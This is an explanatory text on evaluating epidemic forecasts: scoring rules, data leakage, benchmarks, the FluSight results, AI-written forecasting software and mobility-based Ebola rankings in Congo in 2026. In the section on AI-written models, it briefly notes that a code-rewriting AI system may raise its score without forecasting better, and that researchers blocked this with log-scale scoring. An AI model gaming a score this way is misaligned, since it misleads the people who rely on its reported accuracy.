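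A pretrained model or a larger network is justified when there are data from many past epidemics, especially for a seasonal disease such as influenza. Bundibugyo virus has had only two small earlier outbreaks, so almost all the training examples would have to come from simulations or other diseases. The modeller can then fine-tune the model on the first few months of local data and compare it with the metapopulation model. In *EpiCastBench*, pretrained models had a less consistent advantage on short series with many zeros, which most Congolese health zones would supply.

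A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data. A curve with eight coefficients can pass exactly through any eight counts and then predict almost anything for the ninth. In a neural network, the usual sign is that error on the training data keeps falling while error on withheld later dates begins to rise. Ruan and colleagues stopped training when error on the withheld dates had not improved for 20 passes through the data.

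Unstable results are another sign of a training problem. When Guo and colleagues trained a graph network called STGCN three times on the same dengue data, its error averaged 119, with a standard deviation of 9.8. The stripped-down PatchTST's error averaged 70.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Errors should also grow fairly smoothly as the forecast horizon lengthens. In Kong and colleagues' Australian test, however, STGCN's error was 723 cases at 17 days, 1,837 at 20 days and 572 at 23 days. Nothing about the epidemic could make the 20th day three times as hard to predict as the 23rd, so a jump like that suggests a problem with the training.

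## How to test a forecast

In a fair test, the tester gives the model only the information that existed on a past date, then compares its forecast with what happened later.

### Recreating a past date

Before running any model, the tester decides what to predict, for which places, how far ahead, and how to score the forecasts. "Cases in Beni next month" is too vague, because it could mean suspected or confirmed cases, counted by date of symptoms or date of report. In a study of extra signals such as internet searches, McDonald and colleagues predicted the seven-day average of reported cases per 100,000 residents in 306 US hospital regions, for each day from 7 to 21 days ahead. They also predicted hotspots, which they defined as regions where that average was at least 25% higher than a week earlier.

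The tester then needs two versions of the data. The model gets the data as they stood on the date of the forecast, and the tester checks the forecast against a later, settled version. Dengue counts in the Americas took 14 weeks on average to settle, so counts taken after two weeks would still be provisional. For Congo, each dated situation report provides one version of the data, if someone saved it.

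Even a correct vintage can mislead a model during training. In the data as they stood on 1 August, the June counts have had weeks of corrections, while the latest counts are still uncorrected. The model therefore learns from corrected counts but has to forecast from uncorrected ones. *Forecasting* (2020), a general review of the field, describes a remedy from economics, which is to build each training example from the figures available at the time. The model can then learn how early counts usually relate to the final ones.

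Next, the tester moves the origin forward. Suppose the data cover 60 weeks and the forecast looks two weeks ahead. The tester trains the model at week 40 and predicts week 42, then adds week 41, retrains and predicts week 43, and so on until the forecast made at week 58. This gives 19 forecasts for each place instead of one. At week 40, the last training example must use inputs that end at week 38, because its answer is the count for week 40. An example with inputs up to week 39 would need the count for week 41, which is not yet known.

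McDonald and colleagues retrained every day on the latest 21 days of data. That is quick for a model with a few coefficients but slow for a large network, so Lyu and colleagues retrained every eight steps. They chose each model's settings on the first training window, using its last 20% for validation, and kept those settings for the rest of the test.

A test should compare every model with the last-value baseline on the same dates and places. McDonald and colleagues used the spread of this baseline's recent errors to give its forecasts a range as well as a single number. A plain autoregression is another useful baseline, and so is the count from the same week last year if the disease is seasonal.

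### Scoring a range

Many forecasts give a range, such as an 80% chance of between 100 and 300 cases. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the interval score, which adds a penalty for missing the truth to the width of the range:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearer end, if the truth is outside)

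Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α is the probability left outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so a miss adds ten points to the score for each case between the observed count and the nearest end of the interval.

| 80% interval | Width | Penalty if the truth is 360 | Score if the truth is 360 | Score if the truth is 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
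| 100 to 300 | 200 | 10 × 60 = 600 | 800 | 200 |
| 50 to 500 | 450 | 0 | 450 | 450 |

The factor of ten encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Raising the upper end of the interval by one case always adds one point to the score, but takes off ten if the true count is above it. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the true count has more than a 10% chance of being higher, and a correct 80% interval leaves a 10% chance on each side.

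The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median forecast, m:

WIS = [½ × |truth − m| + sum over all intervals of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

K is the number of intervals. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams, asks for 11. With no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error, so its unit is cases. If both forecasts in the table had a median of 200 and no other intervals, and the true count were 360, the first would have a WIS of (80 + 80) / 1.5 = 107 and the second (80 + 45) / 1.5 = 83.

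An older alternative, the logarithmic score, depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If that probability was zero, the penalty is infinite. Bracher and colleagues prefer the WIS for a new disease because large misses are common, but they accept that the logarithmic score may be better when one badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasts from wastewater, calculates it for each date as the proportion of locations whose interval contained the true value. Coverage of 80% intervals should be close to 80%, but an overall figure can hide serious failures. Suppose 800 forecasts come from quiet weeks and 200 from weeks of rapid growth. If the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time in quiet weeks and 20% of the time during growth, overall coverage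 is exactly 80%. Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals are, so it needs to be reported with the interval score.

### Scoring outbreaks and small places separately

McDonald and colleagues divided their results into periods of rising, flat and falling cases. The median forecasts tended to be too low when cases were rising and too high when they were falling. Lyu and colleagues marked outbreak periods using each region's complete record, including later dates. This is legitimate because they used the labels only to group the forecast scores, not as input to the model.

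A model that always predicts a surge will do well if the tester scores only the rises, so the tester should also count false alarms. Hu and colleagues counted them for their model that represents the reporting system. They defined a surge as a rise of at least 20% in US influenza admissions over two weeks and gave every model the provisional counts. Precision is the share of alarms followed by a surge, and recall is the share of surges that had an alarm.

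| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 41% | 36% |
| ContiFormer, a neural network | 53% | 48% |
| Hu and colleagues' model | 69% | 72% |

The paper attributes ContiFormer's low recall to missing reports, which made recent weeks look like a decline. None of the competing methods was designed to correct for reporting delays, so a simple model with a good nowcast might close much of the gap.

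Each place needs its own score too, because total raw error mostly measures accuracy in large cities. Suppose a city has 10,000 cases and 50 villages have 10 each. Model A predicts 9,000 for the city and the correct number for every village, so its total error is 1,000. Model B predicts 9,600 for the city and zero for every village, so its total error is lower, at 900, even though it missed the epidemic in all 50 villages.

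Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, suggest also scoring the logarithms of the forecast and the truth. With one added to each number to avoid the logarithm of zero, model A has an average error of 0.002 and model B 2.35. Taking logarithms also gives equal errors to forecasts that overestimate or underestimate the growth rate by the same amount. If 100 cases become 200, a forecast of no growth is wrong by 100 cases, while a forecast of 400 cases, which doubles the growth rate, is wrong by 200. On the log scale, both errors are 0.69.

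The tester must take logarithms of the forecast and observed counts before scoring, because taking the logarithm of a finished score can reward overconfidence. The result also depends on the number added to each count before taking its logarithm. When Bosse and colleagues added 0.001 instead of one to European COVID-19 data, the smallest countries dominated the average score. Reporting scores on both the original and logarithmic scales makes sense because they suit different decisions.

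A score can be meaningless when the data contain many zeros. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found an example in US rain-gauge records, where about 73% of days were dry. On one common error measure, a pretrained model scored 0.6398, the same as a forecast that it would never rain. Most Congolese health zones also report zero cases in most weeks, so a tester should always score an all-zero forecast for comparison.

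### How information leaks into a test

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information during a test that a real forecaster would not have had. The crudest form is dividing dates at random between training and testing. The model may then be trained on 14 and 16 August and tested on 15 August, which it can estimate well by averaging the two. Seven-day averages make this worse, because consecutive values share six of their seven days. All test outcomes should come after the training data, and no test average should include days from a training average.

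Information about a test district can leak into training through its neighbours, even if the district itself is withheld. Suppose a model is trained on Butembo and tested on nearby Beni over the same months. If the model takes the date as an input, it can learn from Butembo which week the wave arrived and apply that to Beni. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which including related series from the same dates changed a small model's error by about 12% on average. To test a model on new districts, it is safer to withhold whole groups of neighbours and also test on later dates. The model can still use Butembo's cases up to the date the forecast is made, since a forecaster in Beni would have known them.

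Revised data are harder to spot because every date looks correct. Aygün and colleagues at Google reported that an AI system that writes forecasting programs had beaten CDC's combined forecast of COVID-19 admissions in 2024/25. Its average WIS was 25.9, against 29.1 for CDC's forecast, an improvement of 11%. However, the Google forecasts used the final counts, while CDC's had used the counts available each week.

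*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) sorted the 1,430 forecasts by how much officials later changed the last available count.

| Later change in the last count | Google's WIS divided by CDC's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where the data were barely revised, Google's forecasts were no better. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts produced 20% of the total improvement. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually all of the gain to the revisions. Heavily revised weeks may also have differed in other ways, such as falling near holidays, so we can't determine the size of the effect from the table alone. A later version of the system did well in live forecasting, where future revisions cannot leak into the forecasts.

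McDonald and colleagues tested the same models on vintages (the data as it stood on each forecast date) and on the final data, so that only the data differed. Average scores looked up to 10% better on the final data. A 10% difference is as large as many of the improvements that developers report for new models. The ranking of indicators also changed. Two indicators from medical insurance claims performed about equally well on the final data, but one was clearly better on the vintages because its early figures needed less correction.

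Movement data can leak later information into a test if they were published after the forecast date. For example, phone data on journeys up to 8 June 2026 were not yet available for a forecast made on 10 June. Flowminder published its figures for Ituri and North Kivu on 29 June, and *Supporting surveillance and response priorities for the 2026 DRC Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) added those for the city of Kisangani on 17 July. The June release also added Nyankunde to the Ituri zones whose phone users Flowminder tracked, so using that list for a forecast dated mid-May would give the model information about which additional zone was going to matter. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026), which simulated forecasts of this outbreak after the fact, used Flowminder's data, so readers need the release dates to interpret its results.

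Even McDonald and colleagues made an exception for Google searches. Google began publishing the search data only in September 2020, so no vintages exist for the first months of the test. The researchers used the final values with no delay for the whole period, reasoning that Google could have published sooner, although the real delay was at least a week throughout 2020. Google searches were the only indicator that improved forecasts on average while cases were rising, and part of that improvement may not have been available at the time.

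Finally, testers can leak information from the test period by trying many versions of a model and reporting the best score. If 20 versions are equally good and luck shifts each measured error by about 5%, the best-scoring version will look roughly 9% better than it is. Lyu and colleagues cut the error by 9% on average by searching for the best combination of add-ons for each model and dataset, a setting they describe as optimistic. In a fair test, the testers choose the version using earlier dates and then run it once on the test period.

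### Models that may have seen the outcome

A pretrained model's training data may include the epidemic used to test it. In *Event Signature Transfer* (2026), TimesFM predicted a wave of influenza-like illness, while two other pretrained models, Chronos-2 and Toto, greatly underestimated it. The forecasts alone cannot show whether TimesFM was trained on data from that wave or was better at forecasting.

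Yang and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to have seen the data in training. They compared forecasts by Chronos, an earlier pretrained model, for rain gauges in its training files and for similar gauges nearby that were not. After adjusting for difficulty, any advantage on the familiar gauges was at most about 5%. They then added copies of data to the training of several models. Most of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to predict the copied data noticeably better, whereas Chronos had probably seen each day of the rain records about once. This is reassuring for obscure data, but a famous series such as US COVID-19 cases appears in many public datasets, so a model may have seen it far more often.

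Testing language models on past events poses a bigger risk because their training data may include the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on forecasting questions about politics, business and other topics, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran into January 2025, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. Their scores were similar on questions that neither model's training data could have covered.

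Telling the models to ignore everything after a given date removed only 48% of their advantage on past events. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. Web search can also expose models to later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model scored 0.24 (lower is better) with pages that contained no later information and 0.108 with pages that revealed the answer despite a date filter.

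Hiding the identity of an epidemic may help show whether a language model is recalling the outcome rather than forecasting it. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a check with three versions of the same task. The first names COVID-19 and gives the dates, the second omits both, and the third also omits the country and replaces the numbers with words. If the model does better with the name, the reason is hard to determine, because the name also lets the model use legitimate knowledge, such as the incubation period.

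*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the most reliable solution, which is to test only on dates after the model's training data end. A model with no web access whose training data end before May 2026 cannot have used data from the Bundibugyo outbreak. Better still, forecasters can publish their predictions before the outcome occurs.

### Scoring arrival forecasts

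To score a ranking, the tester removes places that already had cases when the forecast was made, then counts how many of the top-ranked places had their first case by the deadline. Suppose 500 health zones are unaffected and eight of them record a case in the next month. If a model's top ten includes four of the eight, its hit rate is 40% and it has found half of the arrivals. A random list of ten would include only 0.16 of the eight on average. But if the ten zones nearest to the outbreak include five of them, the model has not improved on ranking zones by distance.

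Distance is the natural baseline for testing a forecast because traditional risk assessments assume that a virus will spread to the surrounding areas (Polity, *Health officials turn to mobile phone data to track Ebola spread*, 2026). *Spatial spread of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Kramer, Pulliam and colleagues, 2016) found that a model using distance, population density and border closures outperformed one using movement estimated from phone records.

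Flowminder reported that eight of the top ten zones in its first Ebola ranking, and 14 of the top 20, had confirmed cases by 1 June. Some of these zones already had cases when the ranking appeared on 28 May, so the figures do not measure how well it predicted new arrivals. Publishing a ranking can also raise its measured accuracy. If officials send more tests to the top zones, they will find more cases there, while an equally affected zone further down may go unnoticed.

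Successful predictions alone don't show that a forecast is reliable. *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping* describes a model that predicted all five observed cases of international spread of Ebola in West Africa one to four weeks ahead. The researchers had set the alarm threshold to catch as many arrivals as possible, so the model also raised alarms for countries with no reported cases, such as Côte d'Ivoire. Epistorm presented a single case in Bukavu, its fourth-ranked destination, as validation of its model. This is weak evidence, because Bukavu is a large city and a ranking by population alone might have placed it just as high.

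If the forecast gives probabilities, the tester can check calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. When there are few arrivals, adding up the probabilities and comparing the total with the number of arrivals is easier. Ten zones with a 30% chance each imply three arrivals, so seven would suggest that the forecast was too low. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to monthly forecasts near the end of Congo's 2018–2020 outbreak. Experts expected too many health zones to reach two cases and too few to reach 20. The total can look right when errors cancel, so Munday and colleagues also calculated the Brier score for each threshold.

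The Brier score needs a baseline too. In the example with 500 zones, a forecast that no zone will have a case scores 8 / 500 = 0.016, which looks excellent even though the forecast is useless.

The error in a forecast arrival date can be measured in days. In *Pooling Mobility Obscures Epidemic Invasion Routes* (2026), a baseline that used only timing was wrong by an average of 5.9 days over 14 tests. Adding commuting reduced the error to 4.6 days, while adding only air travel increased it to 6.4. With so few tests, one or two places could account for these differences. An average error in days also leaves out places that the virus never reached, so false alarms need to be counted separately.

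### Warning signs in a published forecast

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The test uses randomly chosen dates | Confirm that every test outcome is later than the training data |
| The developers downloaded the case data after the outbreak | Ask for the vintages, or compare scores where counts changed little and where they changed a lot |
| Movement data cover the right dates but have no release date | Find out when a forecaster could first have obtained them |
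| The test regions border the training regions | Repeat the test with whole groups of neighbours withheld and on later dates |
| The developers report the best of many versions | Ask whether they chose it before seeing the test scores |
| A pretrained model predicts a well-known past epidemic | Compare the end of its training data with the test dates, and check whether it could search the web |
| There is no simple baseline | Score the last value, an all-zero forecast or a ranking by distance |
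| One average covers all places and dates | Ask for scores by size of place, on the log scale and during rises |
| The forecast has ranges but no coverage figures | Count how often the truth fell inside them, especially during rises |
| An arrival forecast lists only its successes | Remove places that already had cases, then count the misses and false alarms |

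## What benchmarks and live forecasting have shown

A benchmark runs many models on the same past data under the same rules. A forecasting hub collects predictions every week and scores them once the outcomes are known. Both give developers less freedom to choose a test that favors their own model, and models have performed worse in them than in papers that introduce new models.

### Eleven spatial models against the last value

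Lyu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, released SpatialEpiBench in May 2026 to test whether giving a model data on which regions border each other improves its forecasts. The benchmark has 11 datasets, nine from the United States and one each from Canada and Australia. Two are weekly, covering flu-like illness and respiratory deaths. The other nine are daily COVID-19 series, such as cases, doctor visits and hospital admissions.

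The team compared 11 spatial models with three methods that ignore the map: ARIMA, DLinear and the last-value baseline. Eight of the spatial models were general designs, and the other three, including EpiGNN and ColaGNN, were built for epidemics. The team retrained each model every eight steps and used it to forecast up to 28 days or four weeks ahead.

Every model beat the last value on fewer than half of its forecasts. This measure is a little unfair to the models because 52% of the daily counts in the Australian data are zero, and when one zero follows another, the last value is exactly right and cannot be beaten. Four of the US series are also running averages or similarly smooth, so their values can hardly change from one day to the next. But almost every model also had a higher average error than the last value, and average error does not depend on ties. For flu, every model did worse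 than the last value one week ahead, and a few did slightly better at four weeks.

During outbreaks, all but two of the models did significantly worse, by up to 12%, than a forecast that repeats the last value, even though that forecast should do badly then because it predicts no growth. The models predicted too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times. In a month-long COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri around New Year, several models forecast only a small rise, and others detected the outbreak when it was nearly over.

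Lyu and colleagues then tried add-ons that build knowledge of epidemics into a model. The largest gains came from those that handle quirks of reporting, which sometimes cut error by more than 20%. One supplies the day of the week or the week of the year, and another leaves zeros and extreme values out of training. Add-ons based on epidemic equations more often cut error by 5–15%. None helped in every case, and adding one without checking did more harm than good on average. The best combination for each model and dataset cut error by 9% on average, but even then the spatial models had no consistent advantage over those without a map.

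### An AI agent's search for a useful map

To check whether the existing models had used the borders badly, the researchers gave the problem to TusoAI, an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites a model's code and keeps the changes that reduce its error. They told it to use the borders and ran it on the flu data for 24 hours with a $20 budget. It tried more than 250 ways of representing the map, such as averaging over neighbours' neighbours.

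The resulting model beat a forecast that repeats the last value on six of the 11 datasets. On four of those six, the best existing spatial model had not beaten the methods that don't use a map. When the researchers removed everything spatial from the new model, it kept much of its improvement and became more accurate on many datasets.

The stripped-down model still used one set of weights, learned from the histories of all regions, but it did not use neighbours' current cases when forecasting a region. Pooling data across places can therefore help even without a good map of how they are connected.

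This result fits other evidence, although one small search on one disease cannot prove that borders are useless. Lyu and colleagues cite *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?*, by Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2025), to support their view that bordering regions often do not have similar epidemics.

They also ran the comparison on three other datasets. The table gives the lowest error they reported for each kind of model, and errors can be compared only within a row.

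| Data | Last value | Best model without a map | Best spatial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 50 US states and Washington DC, 7 days ahead | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.859 |
| COVID-19 cases, 295 US hospital regions, 7 days ahead | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.845 |
| COVID-19 cases, 20 Italian regions | 0.646 | 0.656 | 0.919 |
| RSV hospital admissions, parts of 14 US states | 0.988 | 0.687 | 0.753 |

Comparing the first two rows tests whether a US state is too large for its neighbours to matter. Using smaller regions did not help. Repeating the last observed value worked well as a forecast except for RSV, a respiratory virus that returns every winter. For RSV, a spatial model beat that forecast by 24%, but TusoAI's model with the map removed did even better.

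### What the benchmark leaves open

The most important limit is that Lyu and colleagues tested data on borders rather than travel, so their results are not evidence against models such as STOEP that start from measured travel flows.

They also scored single-number forecasts, not ranges. A model that is no more accurate on average than repeating the last value could still be useful if it gave a reliable warning that cases might triple.

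The models had only 100 daily observations for training and validation, little more than three months of data. For a forecast 28 days ahead, that gives at most 61 examples per region, and the researchers set aside a fifth of the window for validation. Large networks probably suffer most from this shortage. Each forecast also used only the last 12 observations, whereas EpiGNN's developers had used 20. When the team doubled the training history on five datasets, DLinear's error on US cases fell by about 10%, but the best model on each dataset stayed the same.

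A model given only 12 weeks of data also can't use the previous year's flu season. The spatial model STGCN had the lowest error of the models tested on the flu data, at 0.824, compared with 1.08 for repeating the most recent value. Repeating the value from the same week a year earlier scored 0.82. The scores may not cover exactly the same weeks, but a network that uses a map should be able to beat this simple method.

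All the models used final, revised data, which may have made the last-value baseline look better than it would in real time. The latest count is often too low when first reported, and the baseline repeats that error in its forecast, while a trained model can learn to correct it.

COVID-19 and flu were already present in nearly all of these regions for most of the test, so the benchmark measures how well models forecast the growth of an outbreak, not its arrival in a new region.

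### Why new models look better in their own papers

The EpiGNN paper reported errors 5.6% and 13.4% lower than the best competing model's. In SpatialEpiBench, EpiGNN was the best spatial model for forecasting US state cases a week ahead, but its error was 8% higher than that of a forecast that simply repeated the last observed value. These results are compatible because a model can be more accurate than other neural networks and still less accurate than a forecast that needs no training.

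A model's measured accuracy also depends on the test period. Lyu and colleagues list four papers on spatial epidemic models, which used between one and five datasets each. All four split the data once, training on the earlier part and testing on the rest. Suppose a model has 15% less error than a forecast that repeats the last observed value while a wave is fading, but 20% more at other times. If the only test period falls while a wave is fading, the paper will report a 15% improvement. Retraining and testing over several years would reveal the higher error at other times.

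Developers also tend to tune their own model more carefully than its rivals, because they know it best. A model that forecasts worse than repeating the last observed value is also less likely to be published. SpatialEpiBench has the opposite bias, since it gives every model the same short window whether or not that suits its design. It also changed the data, training and baselines together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the disagreement.

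Its main result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' tests of MiCA, in which three graph neural networks also performed worse than plain autoregression.

### Ten thousand single outbreaks

Machine learning might help even without spatial models, by learning from other outbreaks how epidemics usually develop. In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, mostly from the United States and going back to smallpox in 1910. They used software to split each long series of counts into single waves of eight to 52 weeks, then tested 11 models, none of which used a map.

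ARIMA and exponential smoothing, a method that gives the most weight to recent counts, used data only from the outbreak they were forecasting. The nine neural networks were trained on 60% of the outbreaks and then made forecasts for others. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true count for four of the models.

| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 67% | 166% |
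| Exponential smoothing | 56% | 100% |
| Plain neural network (MLP) | 65% | 68% |
| Transformer (TFT) | 50% | 73% |

The errors are large even one week ahead, partly because a forecast that is off by two when the true count is two has an error of 100%. Four weeks ahead, the networks are clearly better. A model fitted only to the current outbreak tends to extend its recent trend, while a network trained on thousands of others can learn that outbreaks eventually peak and decline. But exponential smoothing was the best model before the peak, when forecasts are most useful to officials, and the transformer was best after it.

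Some of the networks' advantage may come from how Adiga and colleagues divided the data. They assigned outbreaks to training and testing at random, so a network could train on a measles wave in one state and be tested on the same wave in a neighboring state. They also added four weeks of data to each end of every outbreak, so consecutive outbreaks in the same place overlap. None of the 11 models was a forecast that simply repeats the last observed value, so the results don't show whether any of the networks would have beaten it.

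### The live record

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub avoided such problems by collecting forecasts before anyone could know the outcome. It combined forecasts from 110 models into an ensemble, which was usually more accurate than the individual models. However, the ensemble's case forecasts were poor, particularly when cases began to rise or fall quickly. Adiga and colleagues note that accuracy varied greatly between phases of the pandemic.

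Combining forecasts can reduce error when some models are too low and others too high, but it helps less when they all miss in the same direction. Suppose 110 people will enter hospital next week, and three models predict 80, 120 and 150. Their errors average 27, but the median forecast, 120, is wrong by only 10. Now suppose all three models wrongly assume that the wave has already peaked, and predict 60, 70 and 80. The median is wrong by 40, the same as the average model. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues for this reason that hubs should value models whose errors are independent of the others'.

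CDC has run a similar challenge for influenza, called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* and CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* give results for three seasons of hospital admission forecasts.

| Season | Models that beat the last value | Rank of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | 5th |
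| 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | 2nd |

These live forecasters did better than the models in SpatialEpiBench when each was compared with a baseline that repeats the last reported value. They had some advantages, since flu returns every winter, the counts are weekly, and teams can bring in other data and fix a model when its forecasts go wrong. They also submitted ranges, so a model could score well if its ranges reflected how uncertain its forecasts were.

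Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts, was the only model to beat the ensemble in 2023–24. It combines gradient boosting with autoregression and learns from several sources of flu data. Its result shows that machine learning can outperform the ensemble in live forecasting, although Flusion is not one of the complex spatial networks.

A more ambitious entry, Influpaint, treats a flu season across all the states like a picture with a missing part and generates the future weeks. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, it came tenth of 17 on the main score in 2022–23, and its 50% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. An earlier version of the paper reports that it finished near the bottom the next season, then joined the top models in 2024–25. Its developers had improved it in the meantime, but one good season after two poor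 ones is weak evidence that the improvement will last.

Over a longer period, no type of model has stayed ahead. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten seasons up to 2024–25. Statistical models generally beat machine learning and mechanistic models in the years when teams forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness. In the later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference. The ensemble was among the best forecasts every year. Experience with the data may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to do better, though the link was statistically significant in only four seasons.

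### Missing the turn

Live forecasts fail at about the same points as the benchmark models. In 2023–24, the flu ensemble's 50% range missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. The models' 95% ranges contained the smallest share of outcomes in the week ending 30 December, when admissions peaked.

The following season was harder to forecast. National admissions peaked at more than 50,000 in the week of 8 February 2025. The two previous seasons had both peaked in December, each at fewer than 30,000. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports two peaks several weeks apart. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon, reports in its *season summary 2025* that its models and good models from other teams predicted the decline far too early. Their errors were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. With so few seasons of hospital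 data to learn from, models would have had little basis for predicting a February peak.

The best flu model that season, PSI-PROF, scored about 9% better than the ensemble. For COVID-19, the ensemble scored best. A simple autoregression that pools data from all the states came second, 7% behind the ensemble, and Delphi's own entry was 27% behind it. For both diseases, most teams' 95% prediction ranges were too narrow.

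Delphi also measured the effect of reporting delays by rerunning one of its flu models with revised data. The model scored about 20% better, with most of the gain before and around the peak. Most changes of model improve scores by less than that. Among the extra signals Delphi tried, emergency department visits helped more than Google searches or wastewater, according to its *season summary 2025 presentation*.

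CDC still warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes. In *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), it combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups, based on data up to 11 November 2026. The combined forecast was for between 8,300 and 34,400 admissions in the week ending 28 November. A hospital manager could see from this that admissions were likely to rise, but the top of the range is about four times the bottom.

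### Forecasting models written by AI

Writing and maintaining a forecasting model takes an expert team a good deal of time. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system that does the writing itself. A language model writes a forecasting program, and a computer runs it on past weeks and scores it. The language model then rewrites the program to try to improve the score. The system keeps every version, so it can return to an old one when the latest changes lead nowhere. It chooses which version to rewrite next by a priority:

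priority = rank + c × (1 / number of versions) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this version)

Rank runs from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the best, and a version gains a visit each time the system creates it or one of its descendants. Google's team set c to 1. Suppose there are 100 versions with 400 visits in total. A version ranked 0.95 with 20 visits has a priority of 0.96, and one ranked 0.90 with a single visit has a priority of 1.00, so the system tries the second one next. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 versions.

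Aygün and colleagues also gave the system short public descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 hub. The system's versions beat the originals in six cases. They then asked it for 26 hybrids, each combining the ideas of two models, and 11 beat both parent models. The most successful hybrids often combined a simple model of past seasons or a plain autoregression with a more complicated model. For example, a seasonal average can supply the usual winter curve while gradient boosting learns the short-term departures from it.

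The paper's boldest claim is that 14 of the strategies beat the hub's ensemble, but that comparison covered only three weeks of forecasts. With dozens of strategies tested, some would probably have beaten the ensemble by luck.

The comparison over the whole 2024–25 season was also retrospective, and the system's 11% advantage came from using revised data. Bracher and Funk found that 28% of that advantage came from a single forecast date, 28 December 2024. Hospital reports over the holidays are especially prone to revision. Bracher and Funk still consider the system's performance impressive because it roughly matched the ensemble after allowing for the revisions.

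The live results are much stronger. During the 2025–26 season, Google submitted weekly forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that a combination of AI-written models consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles. According to Bracher and Funk, the combination topped the leaderboard for all three diseases.

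This success does not confirm the earlier 11% figure, because Google's system now combines many programs, while the 2024–25 version picked one each week. Bracher and Funk also caution that rankings can change a lot between seasons. FluSight's history supports this, since no type of model has stayed at the top.

Martinson and colleagues also found that the choice of score affects the code the AI writes. A system that rewrites code to improve a score may find ways to do that without forecasting better. Measuring forecast errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this in their retrospective tests. They used a second automated check to make sure that each program followed the epidemiological theory it was supposed to implement.

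Of the three diseases, RSV is the most like a new one, because the system had little past data on it to learn from. But it is still quite different, since RSV returns every winter and hospitals throughout the United States report their admissions each week. A forecaster in Ituri in May 2026 had a few weeks of counts from an overloaded laboratory and needed to know which health zones the virus would reach, which none of these hubs asks its teams to predict.

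## Predicting where Ebola would appear in Congo in 2026

Three groups published predictions about the Congolese outbreak within three weeks of its declaration on 15 May. Flowminder and Epistorm estimated where infected people would travel, and the CDC projected how many people the virus might infect. These predictions can now be checked against case reports up to early December.

Flowminder had the simplest method. It ranked health zones by how often phones from the worst-affected zones later appeared there, without using a model trained on past outbreaks. The ranking gave no probabilities or dates. Flowminder used case reports only to identify the worst-affected zones.

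### Three rankings in a month

| Report | Phones followed | Measure | Zones left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Present in Bunia, Mongbwalu or Rwampara, 3–23 April | Share of phones that appeared in each zone by 24 May | 63 | 8 of the 10 other affected zones were in the top 30 |
| 4 June | The same | The same | 79 | 14 of the top 20 had confirmed cases by 1 June |
| 29 June | Present on at least two days in those zones or Nyankunde, 4–17 May | Average days per phone in each zone, 18 May–8 June | 66 | 21 of the top 30 and 6 of the next 30 had confirmed cases by 25 June |

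Lita led the May ranking with 21.6% of the phones. Nizi had 16.3%, Bambu 12.0%, Beni 1.0% and Goma 0.14%. Flowminder compared the ranking with confirmed cases up to 27 May and found two affected zones outside the top 30, Goma in 45th place and Miti Murhesa in South Kivu in 126th. Lita had no confirmed or suspected cases. The analysts thought its visitors might have come from parts of the source zones that the virus had not reached, but they also advised responders to check how well surveillance was working in Lita.

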